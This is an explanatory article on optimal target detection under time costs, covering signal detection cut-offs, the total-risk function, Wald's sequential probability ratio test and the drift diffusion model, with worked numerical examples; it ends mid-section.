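# Deciding whether a target is present when time is costly: the total-risk function and the optimal observer

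## The detection task and the best decision after a fixed look

Target detection is the task of deciding whether a particular object or signal is present. Radiologists do it when they search a mammogram for a tumour, and airport staff do it when they check an X-ray of a suitcase. The evidence is noisy, so even a careful observer will sometimes report a target that is not there or miss one that is. A longer look makes both errors rarer, but the time it takes also has a cost. In Bayesian decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty by expected cost, the costs of errors and time can be added to give the total risk. Perception researchers use a theoretical observer that minimises the total risk as a benchmark for people.

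In the oldest part of the theory, the observer does not choose how long to look. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage during a prescribed interval and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Psychologists applied the same mathematics to human listeners and viewers. The resulting signal detection theory is still the standard account of yes-or-no decisions about faint stimuli.

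### One display, four outcomes

Chen and Perona (2014), in *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search*, describe a simple display for such a task. A trial starts with a mark at the centre of the screen, and the subject must keep looking at it throughout. Then several bars appear. At most one is the target, at 0°, and the rest are distractors, tilted at 20°, for example. The subject presses one key for "present" or another for "absent" and learns whether the answer was right.

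In Chen and Perona's version the bars stay on the screen until the subject answers. Suppose instead that the experimenter removes them after a quarter of a second. The subject then has no influence on how much evidence there is, and the only thing left to choose is the answer. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Answer "present" | Answer "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| **Target in the display** | Hit | Miss |
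| **No target in the display** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the share of target displays that end in a miss, and the false-alarm rate is the share of target-free displays that end in a false alarm. Every target display ends in either a hit or a miss, and every target-free display ends in either a false alarm or a correct rejection, so these two rates completely describe performance on each kind of display. The overall error rate also depends on how common targets are.

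### Prior, likelihood ratio and log odds

Before the bars appear, the observer knows only π, the prior probability that a target is present. If the experimenter puts a target in one of every five displays, π is 0.2, and the odds that a target is present are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

The look then adds evidence. In the simplest case, the display has a single bar, and the evidence is x, the observer's noisy internal reading of how target-like the bar is. The reading varies from trial to trial even when the bar stays the same. Suppose that x is normally distributed with variance 1, and that its mean is 0 for a distractor and 1.5 for a target. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′ ("d-prime"), which is 1.5 in this example. It measures how well the evidence separates the two cases, regardless of how the observer uses that evidence.

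The two distributions overlap, so most readings could have come from either kind of bar. What matters is how much more readily one kind produces a given reading than the other. This is the likelihood ratio: the probability density of x when the target is present, divided by its density when the target is absent. For the two normal distributions it works out as

ln LR = −(x − 1.5)²/2 + x²/2 = 1.5x − 1.125,

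where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio is 1 at x = 0.75, halfway between the means, and grows steadily with x.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence. In terms of odds it is a multiplication: the odds of presence after the look equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log odds of presence = ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln LR.

When the log odds are zero, "present" and "absent" are equally probable, and positive values favour "present". The sum form is convenient because each independent piece of evidence adds its own log likelihood ratio.

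For a reading of 1.2, the two terms have opposite signs. The log likelihood ratio is 0.675, so a target is about twice as likely as a distractor to produce this reading. The log prior odds are ln(1/4), or −1.386. The sum is −0.711, which corresponds to a probability of about 33% that a target is present. The reading has raised that probability from 20%, but the target is still more likely to be absent.

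### The best cut-off

Whether the observer should therefore answer "absent" depends on what the errors cost. Let L_F be the cost of a false alarm and L_M the cost of a miss. Each is the difference in value between the wrong and the right answer to the same display, so any reward for being right is already in it. Write p for the probability of presence after the look. The answer "present" is wrong with probability 1 − p and has an expected cost of L_F(1 − p). The answer "absent" is wrong with probability p and has an expected cost of L_M p. "Present" is the cheaper answer when

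p / (1 − p) > L_F / L_M.

The left side is the odds of presence, which Bayes' rule gives as the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the prior odds leaves the rule for a fixed look: answer "present" if

LR > (1 − π)L_F / (π L_M),

and otherwise answer "absent". At exact equality the two answers cost the same.

Choosing the answer with the lower expected cost for each reading separately also gives the lowest average cost over the whole run of trials, as Efendi, Dulek and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*. The average cost of any rule is a sum over all possible readings, where each term is the expected cost of the rule's answer to that reading, weighted by how often the reading occurs. No term depends on the answers to other readings, so minimizing each term minimizes the sum. Choosing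 between the answers at random never improves on this.

On a log scale, the cut-off is ln((1 − π)/π) + ln(L_F/L_M). Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that because the two terms add, the rarity of targets and the losses from errors shift the cut-off independently. In his example of a baggage screener, the two effects conflict. Weapons are very rare, which raises the cut-off, but missing one can be disastrous, which lowers it. If one bag in a thousand held a weapon and a miss were a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the two effects would nearly cancel, and the screener should stop any bag whose X-ray was even slightly more typical of bags with weapons than of bags without.

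For the single bar with π = 0.2, the cut-off ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 if both errors are equally bad. Landy's formula for normal distributions with equal variance puts the cut-off on the reading x at d′/2 + ln(4)/d′. This is 0.75 + 1.386/1.5, or about 1.67, which is above the average reading for a target. The observer gives a false alarm on about 5% of target-free displays and misses about 57% of the targets.

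The cut-off that gives a 57% miss rate is still the best one for these costs. Because four displays in five are target-free, the misses and false alarms together make up errors on only about 15% of all trials. Lowering the cut-off to the halfway point of 0.75 would reduce the miss rate to 23% but raise the false-alarm rate to 23%. The observer would then be wrong on 23% of all trials, compared with 20% for answering "absent" every time without looking.

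If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the cost ratio cancels the prior odds and the cut-off ratio falls to 1. The best cut-off is then the halfway point, where both error rates are about 23%. An observer who kept the old cut-off would still make fewer errors, but the average cost per trial would be 0.49 instead of 0.36, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 4. The observer should now answer "present" for the earlier reading of 1.2, although the probability of a target is still only 33%.

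Someone who lacks a prior or agreed costs can instead aim to catch as many targets as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below some limit. The best rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Efendi and colleagues also set out. The limit on false alarms then determines the cut-off, in place of the prior and the costs.

### More than one bar

The same rule covers a display with M bars, where M is the set size. Only the likelihood ratio needs recalculating. Assume that a target, if there is one, is equally likely to be at any location and that the noise at each location is independent of the noise at the others. Each bar has its own local likelihood ratio, which compares "this bar is the target" with "this bar is a distractor". If the target is at one particular location, all the other bars are distractors, exactly as they would be in a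 target-free display, so their contributions cancel and only the local ratio of that one bar remains. Averaging over the M places where the target could be gives the ratio for the whole display:

LR = (LR₁ + LR₂ + … + LR_M) / M.

Chen and Perona give this in logarithmic form. Suppose four bars have local ratios of 12, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With π = 0.2 and equal costs, the cut-off is 4. The average ratio is 3.25, so the best answer is "absent". A single bar with a ratio of 12 would have been enough for "present". The extra bars matter because each is another place where the target could have been, and where noise could look like a target.

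### What the ideal observer is ideal relative to

An observer that follows the rule is an ideal observer, a theoretical observer that makes the best possible use of specified evidence under specified costs. In *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance*, Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014) define it as the observer that always picks the response with the highest average utility, where each possible state of the world is weighted by its probability given the input data. They stress that it usually has no free parameters and is not meant as a model of real observers. Researchers use it to identify which properties of a stimulus are useful for a task and as an exact benchmark for real performance. It can also suggest hypotheses about how real observers work.

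An observer is ideal only for a given choice of evidence, prior and costs. The evidence is the least obvious of these. It can be the pattern of light that reaches the eye, the number of photons that each receptor catches, or the output of a model of later nerve cells. Each step can lose information, and each choice gives a different ideal observer with its own error rates.

A wrong assumption about the evidence can produce an "optimal" observer that people outperform. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) showed four people 19 patches of visual noise for 250 milliseconds. The subjects reported whether a small striped target was present and, if so, clicked where it had been. In separate sessions, a cue marked the one relevant location, so the researchers could measure how detectable the target was at each location. They used these measurements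 to calculate the best possible search accuracy, assuming that the noise in the subjects' responses to different locations was independent. All four subjects did slightly better than the calculated optimum. Correlated noise amounting to about 45% of the total noise variance was enough to account for this, so the independence assumption was probably wrong.

The prior has to match how often targets actually occur. In the single-bar example with equal costs, an observer who wrongly believed that half the displays held a target would put the cut-off at 0.75 and be wrong on 23% of trials instead of 15%. The same holds in QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, a lecture with computer simulations, where the decision maker can keep drawing samples. For every true frequency tried, between 0.1 and 0.9, expected loss was lowest when the starting prior equaled that frequency.

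As for the costs, the two cut-offs in the example are both ideal, each for its own costs, and one of them misses more than twice as many targets as the other. A high miss rate is therefore no evidence of a bad decision unless one knows what the errors cost the person who made them. (People do tend to move their cut-off less far than priors and rewards warrant, as Ackermann and Landy (2015) report in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*.)

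### How long to look

All of this assumes that the length of the look is fixed. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, defined the signal detection problem for a fixed observation interval, from 0 to T. More than fifty years later, Chen and Perona wrote that the ideal observers for visual search still covered only fixed display times. Under that restriction, the observer should use the whole interval, because looking longer carries no penalty and the extra evidence can only help.

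Outside the laboratory, the observer usually decides when to stop looking, and each additional look helps less than the one before. According to Swets and Birdsall (1967), in *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, d′ grows as the square root of the number of independent observations when an observer combines them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In the single-bar example, with π = 0.2 and equal costs, the observer makes errors on 15% of trials after one look, 10% after two looks of the same length, 7% after three and 5% after four.

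Swets and Birdsall distinguish two ways of choosing the number of looks. The observer can fix it before the trial begins, based on the signal strength, the prior and the costs, or decide after each look whether to take another. In the second case, the trial may end after a clear first reading or continue after an ambiguous one. The fixed-look rule gives the best answer whenever looking ends, but it does not determine when to stop because it leaves out the cost of time spent looking.

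## The total-risk function: pricing misses, false alarms and time

To know when to stop looking, the observer needs a price for time as well as for errors. Let c be the cost of one second and T the time from the appearance of the display to the answer. The total risk of a way of looking and answering is

R = π L_M P(answer "absent" | present) + (1 − π) L_F P(answer "present" | absent) + c E[T],

where E[T] is the mean of T over all trials. The miss term multiplies the share of displays that hold a target by the miss rate and by the cost of a miss. The false-alarm term does the same for target-free displays. The time term needs no separate prior, because the mean already covers both kinds of display in the proportions in which they occur: E[T] = π E[T | present] + (1 − π) E[T | absent].

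L_M and L_F can be in points, dollars or any other currency, and c is in the same currency per second. The probabilities have no units, so all three terms are in that currency and can be added. In the single-bar example with π = 0.2, the observer loses 4 points for a miss and 1 point for a false alarm. With the cut-off at the halfway point, the observer loses 0.36 points per trial to errors. If the look lasts a quarter of a second and the observer loses 0.2 points per second, time adds 0.05 points, and the total risk is 0.41 points per trial.

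The risk is a long-run average over trials. Every trial carries a penalty for the time used, and trials with a wrong answer carry an additional penalty for the error. Delays that no decision rule can change, such as the time it takes to press a key, add the same amount to every rule's risk, so they do not affect which rule is best.

### From observations to seconds

The formula comes from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the number of observations depends on their results. Abraham Wald developed the field in the 1940s. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, the field's most widely used loss combines a constant cost for each observation with a loss that depends on the final decision and the truth. Counting seconds instead of observations gives the time term above.

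Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a rule for when to stop sampling. His best-known result is that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The costs of errors and sampling appear only in the proof of this result. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved it in 1948 by minimizing an average risk, as Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) recount in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, takes a similar route. Its proof introduces losses, priors and sampling costs, none of which are in the theorem, and adds them up exactly as in R.

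### The same risk in seconds or in errors

Multiplying L_M, L_F and c by the same number multiplies the risk of every rule by that number, so the best rule doesn't change. The lecture notes treat this as a choice of units. In one of their exercises, either error costs $20 and an observation costs $1. An error is then worth 20 observations, as it would be if the prices were 20 cents and 1 cent. The best rule depends on L_M, L_F and c only through the ratios L_M/c and L_F/c, which are both in seconds when c is measured per second.

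If misses and false alarms have the same cost L, a single ratio remains, the error price η = L/c. Dividing the total risk by c then gives the version in Chen's *Quantum of Vision* (2016), a doctoral thesis on vision under time pressure:

risk in seconds = E[T] + η × error rate.

In Chen's example, a lioness watches a herd of buffalo at night and must decide whether an animal is weak enough to attack. Here η might be the time she would waste trying and failing to overpower a strong one. Chen suggests that η is higher when she is hungry and lower when she is well hidden and can keep watching. The second suggestion seems to be a mistake. If hiding reduces the loss from each second of watching, an error of the same size is equivalent to more seconds, so η goes up.

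Dividing the total risk by L instead gives the version that Chen and Perona used in 2014:

risk in errors = error rate + C_time × E[T].

C_time is the cost of one second, measured in errors. It equals c/L, or 1/η, so if one error is as bad as two seconds of delay, C_time is 0.5. Plots in a later chapter of the thesis, Chen's *Optimality Analysis of Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2016), show η = 2 beside C_time = 0.5 and η = 20 beside C_time = 0.05.

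Equal error costs are only a simplification, and neither version requires them. The model in *Speed versus accuracy in visual search* (Chen and Perona, 2015) has separate costs for false alarms and misses, each relative to the cost of time.

Written out in full, Chen and Perona's 2014 formula adds the error probability and time cost for target displays to those for target-free displays, without weighting either kind of display by how common it is. This is harmless if half the displays hold a target, because the sum is then exactly twice the total risk. Chen and Perona do assume an even prior for their main calculation, and they include the prior in the total risk in an appendix. Pabbaraju and colleagues use a similar unweighted sum and state that it is equivalent to the full risk when the priors are even and the error costs are equal.

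With other priors, the rule with the lowest unweighted sum can be the wrong one. When π is 0.2 and the errors cost the same, the false-alarm and miss rates of the best cut-off for the single bar add up to 0.62. The halfway cut-off takes the same looking time and has a lower sum, 0.45, but it makes the observer wrong on more trials.

### Why the risk is a sum

Chen explains why the function adds errors to seconds, rather than multiplying them or squaring one of them, by starting from a problem that doesn't weigh errors against time. The goal is to minimize the mean time while keeping the error rate at or below some cap. People often have this goal. Akofor (2026) notes in *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* that a user may accept a certain probability of error and want to reach that level with as few samples as possible.

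The standard tool for such problems is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces a limit on some quantity with a charge for it. If the cap is e, the function to minimize is

E[T] + λ (error rate − e),

where the multiplier λ is a number of seconds per error. The product λe is the same for every rule, so dropping it does not change which rule is best. What remains is Chen's risk, with λ in the place of η.

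One can check the link directly. Suppose that a rule minimizes E[T] + η × error rate, and that it has mean time t and an error rate of exactly e. Any other rule, with mean time t′ and error rate e′, must then satisfy

t + ηe ≤ t′ + ηe′.

If the other rule respects the cap, e′ is at most e, so the right side is at most t′ + ηe. Therefore t ≤ t′, so no rule within the cap is faster. *Optimal sequential testing of two simple hypotheses in presence of control variables* (2008) gives the corresponding theorem for separate caps on the two kinds of error, each with its own multiplier. The step is familiar to statisticians, and *Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size* (2021) calls it "almost trivial".

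When the two error rates have separate caps, dividing R by c gives their multipliers: πL_M/c for the miss rate and (1 − π)L_F/c for the false-alarm rate. Each multiplier combines a loss with a prior probability. A multiplier of 2 seconds on the miss rate could therefore mean that a miss is as bad as spending 10 more seconds and a fifth of the displays contain a target, or that a miss is as bad as spending 4 more seconds and half of them do.

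Lagrange multipliers also connect this problem to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which concerns tests with a limit on false alarms. *Optimal sequential multiple hypothesis tests* (2008) points out that a standard proof of the lemma uses the multiplier method implicitly, and that Bayesian testing can be seen as a variant of the method. When the task is to notice that a signal has started, the observer can minimize the delay under a cap on the probability of a false alarm, or minimize a combination of delay and false-alarm probability. *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models* (2026) also relates these two problems through Lagrange multipliers.

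### A stricter cap means a higher price

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the shortest possible mean time falls as the cap on the error rate rises. If λ is 10 seconds, allowing one more error per hundred trials saves about 0.1 seconds per trial.

The single bar can serve as an example once more. Suppose that the observer must fix the number of quarter-second looks in advance, that π is 0.2 and that both errors cost the same. (An observer who can decide after each look whether to take another will do better.)

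| Looks | Time | Error rate | Extra seconds per error avoided by the last look | Risk at η = 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 20.0% | – | 2.00 s |
| 1 | 0.25 s | 15.1% | 5 | 1.76 s |
| 2 | 0.50 s | 10.3% | 5 | 1.53 s |
| 3 | 0.75 s | 7.1% | 8 | 1.46 s |
| 4 | 1.00 s | 5.0% | 12 | 1.50 s |
| 5 | 1.25 s | 3.5% | 17 | 1.60 s |

With a cap of 8%, the observer needs three looks. Three looks also give the lowest risk when an error counts as much as about 8 to 12 seconds, because a third look is worth its time in that range but a fourth is not. Tightening the cap to 6% makes a fourth look necessary, and four looks are best when an error counts as much as about 12 to 17 seconds. The stricter cap implies a higher weight on errors because avoiding each additional error takes more looking than avoiding the one before. If the cap is above 20%, the observer can meet it by answering "absent" at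 once. Loosening it further saves no time, so the multiplier is zero.

Each number of looks is best for a range of weights on errors and time, because the observer can only take a whole number of looks. Pabbaraju and colleagues found the same in a task where the observer tosses a biased coin until it is clear enough which side the bias favours. The best rule is to stop when the numbers of heads and tails differ by a certain amount, and each amount is best for a range of weights.

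Anyone who caps error rates is therefore also deciding, at least roughly, how much each error matters relative to one more observation. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies this to companies that run online experiments, for example to compare two versions of a web page. A company that chooses its rates of false positives and false negatives is making this decision implicitly, even if nobody there has ever discussed it.

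### A fast observer and a slow one

Suppose that two people do the same search task. One takes 0.5 seconds on average and makes errors on 10% of trials. The other takes 0.9 seconds and makes errors on 3%. If misses and false alarms cost the same, their risks at two error prices are:

| Observer | Mean time | Error rate | Risk at η = 2 s | Risk at η = 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 s | 10% | 0.70 s | 1.50 s |
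| Slow | 0.9 s | 3% | 0.96 s | 1.20 s |

The fast observer does better when an error counts as 2 seconds of lost time, and the slow one does better when it counts as 10. They tie when 0.5 + 0.10η = 0.9 + 0.03η, which gives η = 0.4/0.07, or about 5.7 seconds. Over a hundred trials, the slow observer spends 40 more seconds and makes seven fewer errors. That is about 5.7 extra seconds per error avoided, so the slow observer does better only when η is larger than that.

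Because the slower observer is more accurate, ranking the two by speed alone or by accuracy alone gives the wrong order for some values of η. The ranking is independent of η only if one observer is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

A third observer who takes 0.7 seconds and makes 8% errors is faster than the slow observer and more accurate than the fast one, but never has the lowest risk of the three. Someone who tossed a coin before each trial to choose between the fast and slow observers' methods would also take 0.7 seconds on average, but would make only 6.5% errors. This mixture therefore has a lower risk than the third observer, and however time is weighted against errors, at least one of the two original methods is as good as the mixture.

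If misses and false alarms carry different penalties, the overall error rate is not enough to calculate the risk. Suppose all the fast observer's errors are false alarms, all the slow observer's errors are misses, and the penalty is 2 seconds for a false alarm and 20 seconds for a miss. The fast observer's risk is still 0.7 seconds, but the slow observer's is now 0.9 + 0.03 × 20, or 1.5 seconds.

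### What the formula assumes

The time term adds as much to the total risk for the tenth second as for the first. This is plausible for a radiologist with a long queue of scans, because each second spent on one scan is taken from the others. It is wrong if the answer becomes useless after a deadline, because the amount added per second must then depend on how much time has already passed.

The formula also uses only the mean of the response times. An observer who always takes 0.9 seconds receives the same time penalty as one who takes 0.5 seconds on nine trials out of ten and 4.5 seconds on the tenth. If very long searches are especially harmful, the formula understates the harm of the second pattern. Using the mean rather than the median also matters in practice, because search times are skewed. Chen reports that their logarithms roughly follow a normal distribution, which puts the mean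 above the median. Median times, which are common in plots of search data, would therefore understate the time penalty.

To use the total-risk function, researchers need to know the relative weights of misses, false alarms and time. Chen told subjects to respond as quickly and as accurately as possible, but this instruction does not fix η, and the fast and slow observers could both reasonably believe that they were following it. An experimenter can set the weights by deducting points for errors and for time, provided that the subjects care about the points. Without such a scheme, researchers have to infer the weights from behaviour, as Chen and Perona did in 2015 by making the penalties for the two errors relative to time free parameters of their model.

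## When to stop looking at one possible location

An observer who decides after each look whether to take another can answer "absent", answer "present", or spend time on one more look. As after a fixed look, the expected loss is L_M p for answering "absent" and L_F(1 − p) for answering "present", where p is the current probability that a target is present. The expected loss of taking another look is harder to calculate, because it depends on what the observer does afterwards, which may include looking again.

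The standard method for such problems is dynamic programming, which prices a choice by assuming that all later choices will be the best ones. Let V(p) be the lowest expected cost that the observer can achieve from now on, and let k be the cost of one look. Then

V(p) = min { L_M p, L_F(1 − p), k + E[V(p′)] },

where p′ is the probability of presence after the next look. The observer doesn't know p′ yet, but Bayes' rule gives its value for each possible reading, and p determines how likely each reading is. V appears on both sides because an observer who looks again will face the same three options with a new probability. A computer can solve the equation by repetition. It starts with the cheaper of the two answers as a first guess at V, puts this guess into the right side to get a better one, and continues until V stops changing.

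### A small example

Suppose each look gives one of two readings, "target-like" or "distractor-like", and the reading is right three times out of four. Each look adds 1 to the loss, an error of either kind adds 20, and half the displays contain a target. A target-like reading multiplies the odds of presence by 3 and a distractor-like reading divides them by 3, so opposite readings cancel. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of target-like readings minus the number of distractor-like ones.

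| Lead | Probability of presence | Cost of answering now | Cost of looking again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 5.2 | Look again |
| 1 | 75% | 5 | 4.2 | Look again |
| 2 | 90% | 2 | 2.8 | Answer "present" |
| 3 | 96% | 0.7 | 1.7 | Answer "present" |

Negative leads have the same costs, with "absent" as the answer. At a lead of 1, the next reading is target-like with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. A target-like reading would raise the lead to 2, where answering costs 2. Any other reading would lower it to 0, where the best continuation costs 5.2. Looking again therefore costs 1 + 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 5.2 = 4.2, which is less than the cost of answering now, 5.

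An observer who considered only the next look would wrongly stop at a lead of 1. If the observer had to answer after that look, a lead of 0 would carry a risk of 10 instead of 5.2, and looking again at a lead of 1 would carry a risk of 6. Looking again is worthwhile only because the observer can keep looking afterward.

The best rule is to stop at a lead of 2 in either direction. It takes 3.2 looks on average and gives errors on 10% of trials, for a total risk of 5.2. If the observer must fix the number of looks in advance, the best number is one, and the total risk is 6.

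### Why the observer continues over a single interval

In the example, the observer keeps looking while p is between 10% and 90%. The values of p at which the observer keeps looking also form an interval for other kinds of evidence. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, derives this from the shape of the cost curves.

The expected cost of any fixed plan for further looking is p times its cost on target displays plus (1 − p) times its cost on target-free displays, so its graph against p is a straight line. At each p, the cost of looking again and then acting optimally is given by the lowest of these lines. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is concave, which means that it can bend downwards but never upwards.

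At p = 0, answering "absent" has zero risk and looking has a risk of at least k, so the risk curve for looking starts above L_M p, the straight line for answering "absent". Because the curve is concave, it can cross that line at most once, so there is at most one point where looking starts to have a lower risk than answering "absent". By the same argument starting from p = 1, there is at most one point where looking starts to have a lower risk than answering "present". The observer should keep looking between these two points and answer outside them.

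The interval can also be empty. In the small example, if the penalty for an error were less than the penalty for four looks, even an observer at 50% should guess at once.

In *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1950) proved the underlying convexity property in a much more general setting, with any number of possible decisions.

### Why the thresholds do not move

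The equation for V contains p but not the time that has passed. Time already spent is the same whatever the observer does next, so it cannot affect the choice. Further looks are still available with the same time penalty, and if the observations are independent and identically distributed, they are as informative as the earlier ones were. An observer whose p is 75% after ten looks is therefore in the same position as one who starts at 75%, and should make the same choice. The ends of the interval are thus constant thresholds.

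The prior affects only where the observer starts. If a quarter of the displays in the small example held a target, the observer would start at 25%, where an observer with an even prior is after one distractor-like reading, and would still stop at 10% or 90%. The log odds start at ln(π/(1 − π)), and each look adds its log likelihood ratio until the sum reaches a threshold. If the prior is already outside the two thresholds, as it can be when targets are rare, the observer does best to answer without looking.

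### Wald's test and what Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Subtracting the log prior odds from both thresholds turns them into constant limits on the log likelihood ratio alone. Under the resulting rule, which is Wald's SPRT, the observer continues while the log likelihood ratio is between the two limits, and answers "present" at the upper one and "absent" at the lower one.

It grew out of a wartime problem. Coleman retells the story from Friedman's memoirs in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard advice was to fix the number of firings beforehand, for example at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that there was no point in continuing. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to Wald.

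In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) considered a choice between two simple hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the observations are distributed. They proved that any test whose false-alarm and miss rates are both no higher than those of an SPRT needs at least as many observations on average as the SPRT, both when the target is present and when it is absent. They assumed that these averages exist for the other test.

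The theorem is about averages, so another test can finish sooner on some trials. It also doesn't determine which SPRT to use, because that choice depends on the costs, through the equation for V.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the result as unexpectedly strong. A rival test with no more errors of either kind than the SPRT cannot be faster on average on target-free displays, even if it takes longer on target displays. The companion notes, *Proof of optimality of the SPRT*, show this using the total risk. Any SPRT that takes at least one look has the lowest possible risk for some choice of costs and prior. The rival cannot have a lower risk, and it makes no more errors, so its average time over all displays must be at least as long. The prior can be chosen as close to 0 as one likes, which makes almost all displays target-free, so the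 rival must be at least as slow on those. With a prior close to 1, the same reasoning applies to target displays.

Wald and Wolfowitz's original proof had gaps. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, points out that they needed to show that their rule always ends. They could not rely on the rule being an SPRT, because their argument that it was one already assumed that it was optimal. Skibinsky repaired this and also extended the theorem to an unrestricted class of rival tests. The original conclusion was still correct, because the probability that an SPRT is still running after n observations shrinks at least geometrically with n.

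### Evidence that arrives continuously

Exact formulas are available if the looks are so short that evidence arrives continuously. For normal readings with sensitivity d′, one look moves the log odds towards the truth by d′²/2 on average, with a variance of d′². Both quantities grow in proportion to looking time, so the variance stays twice the mean, and one number, the drift rate m, describes the evidence completely. The log odds rise by m per second on average when there is a target and fall by m per second when there is none, and their variance grows by 2m per second in both cases. For the single bar of the earlier examples, where d′ is 1.5 for a quarter of a second, m is 4.5 per second.

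Psychologists call this process the drift diffusion model. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) showed that five of the six models they analysed of choices between two alternatives can be reduced to it.

Suppose that half the displays hold a target and that misses and false alarms both have the error price η. By symmetry, the thresholds are at A and −A. In a continuous stream the log odds cannot jump over a threshold, so they are exactly at A or −A when the observer stops. At A, the odds that the answer is right are e^A to 1, and therefore

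error rate = 1/(1 + e^A).

The mean time follows from Wald's identity: the average total of a sum of independent steps is the average number of steps times the average size of a step. In the continuous version, the mean log odds at the end of a target trial equal m times the mean time. These log odds are A on trials with a right answer and −A on trials with a wrong one, so their mean is A times (1 − 2 × error rate), which is A tanh(A/2). Hence

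mean time = (A/m) tanh(A/2).

The total risk in seconds is the mean time plus η times the error rate. Setting its derivative with respect to A to zero gives

e^A − e^(−A) + 2A = ηm.

The left side always increases with A, so the equation has exactly one solution, which depends only on the product of the error penalty and the drift rate.

| Drift rate m | Error price η | Threshold A | Error rate | Mean time | Total risk |
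|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per second | 5 s | 2.69 | 6.4% | 0.59 s | 0.90 s |
| 4 per second | 20 s | 4.27 | 1.4% | 1.04 s | 1.31 s |
| 2 per second | 5 s | 1.86 | 13.5% | 0.68 s | 1.35 s |
| 1 per second | 5 s | 1.12 | 24.5% | 0.57 s | 1.80 s |

Quadrupling the error price cuts the errors by more than three quarters and less than doubles the time. The effect of difficulty is less obvious. When the drift rate falls from 4 to 2, the best observer looks longer and still makes more errors. When it falls to 1, the best observer looks for slightly less time than at 4 and gets a quarter of the answers wrong, because certainty has become too expensive. An observer who gives up early on a faint target may therefore be behaving optimally. (This assumes that the observer knows the drift rate before the trial.)

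Changing the prior doesn't change the thresholds. If one display in five holds a target, the log odds start at −1.39 instead of 0. With m = 4 and η = 5, the mean time then drops from 0.59 to 0.38 seconds. The overall error rate stays at 6.4% because every trial ends at the same level of certainty, but more of the errors are misses.

### Where the saving comes from

An observer with the same drift rate and error penalty would do considerably worse if the looking time had to be fixed in advance. After T seconds, the log odds have a mean of ±mT and a variance of 2mT, so the error rate is Φ(−√(mT/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 4 and η = 5, the best fixed time is about 0.60 seconds, which gives errors on 13.7% of trials and a total risk of 1.28 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for the SPRT.

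The two observers spend almost the same time on average but divide it differently between trials. When the fixed look ends, the log odds are beyond ±2.69 on about 46% of trials, so the observer has collected more evidence than the SPRT requires. On about another 20%, the log odds are between −1 and 1, and the better answer has at most a 73% chance of being right. These trials produce more than half of all the errors. The SPRT stops early when the evidence is clear and looks longer when it is not, so its looking times vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 seconds.

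To match the SPRT's 6.4% error rate, a fixed look would have to last 1.16 seconds, about twice the SPRT's mean time. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates such savings for continuous Gaussian evidence and equal limits on the two error rates. The SPRT always reduces the mean time by between 36% and 75%, and the reduction grows with the required accuracy. It is 46% at an error rate of 10%, 51% at 5% and 58% at 1%, and reaches 70% only at an error rate of about 2 in 10 million.

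Doerks and colleagues found that when the limits on the two errors are unequal, the saving can be arbitrarily close to zero, measured on whichever kind of trial takes longer on average.

The saving also occurs with discrete observations. In Lehmann's example, each observation is a success or a failure, and the task is to decide whether the success rate is 5% or 17%. With error limits of 5% and 10%, a fixed sample needs 57 observations, while an SPRT needs about 30 on average. In QuantEcon's simulations, where an error incurs the same loss as 80 draws, the best fixed sample for even priors has nine draws, and the sequential rule has a lower expected loss for every prior tried.

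Separate observations make the formulas inexact, because the last one usually carries the evidence past the threshold. This overshoot makes the observer a little more certain than necessary. In Lehmann's example, Wald's approximate thresholds for error rates of 5% and 10% produce rates of 3.1% and 9.9%. Overshoot also complicates the proof of the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the theorem follows from Wald's lower bound on the mean number of observations if there is no overshoot. Otherwise, the proof still needs the argument from total risk.

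### When misses cost more than false alarms

When the looking time is fixed, the observer can respond to a higher penalty for misses only by moving the single cut-off, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. An observer who controls the looking time has two thresholds and can also reduce misses by looking longer.

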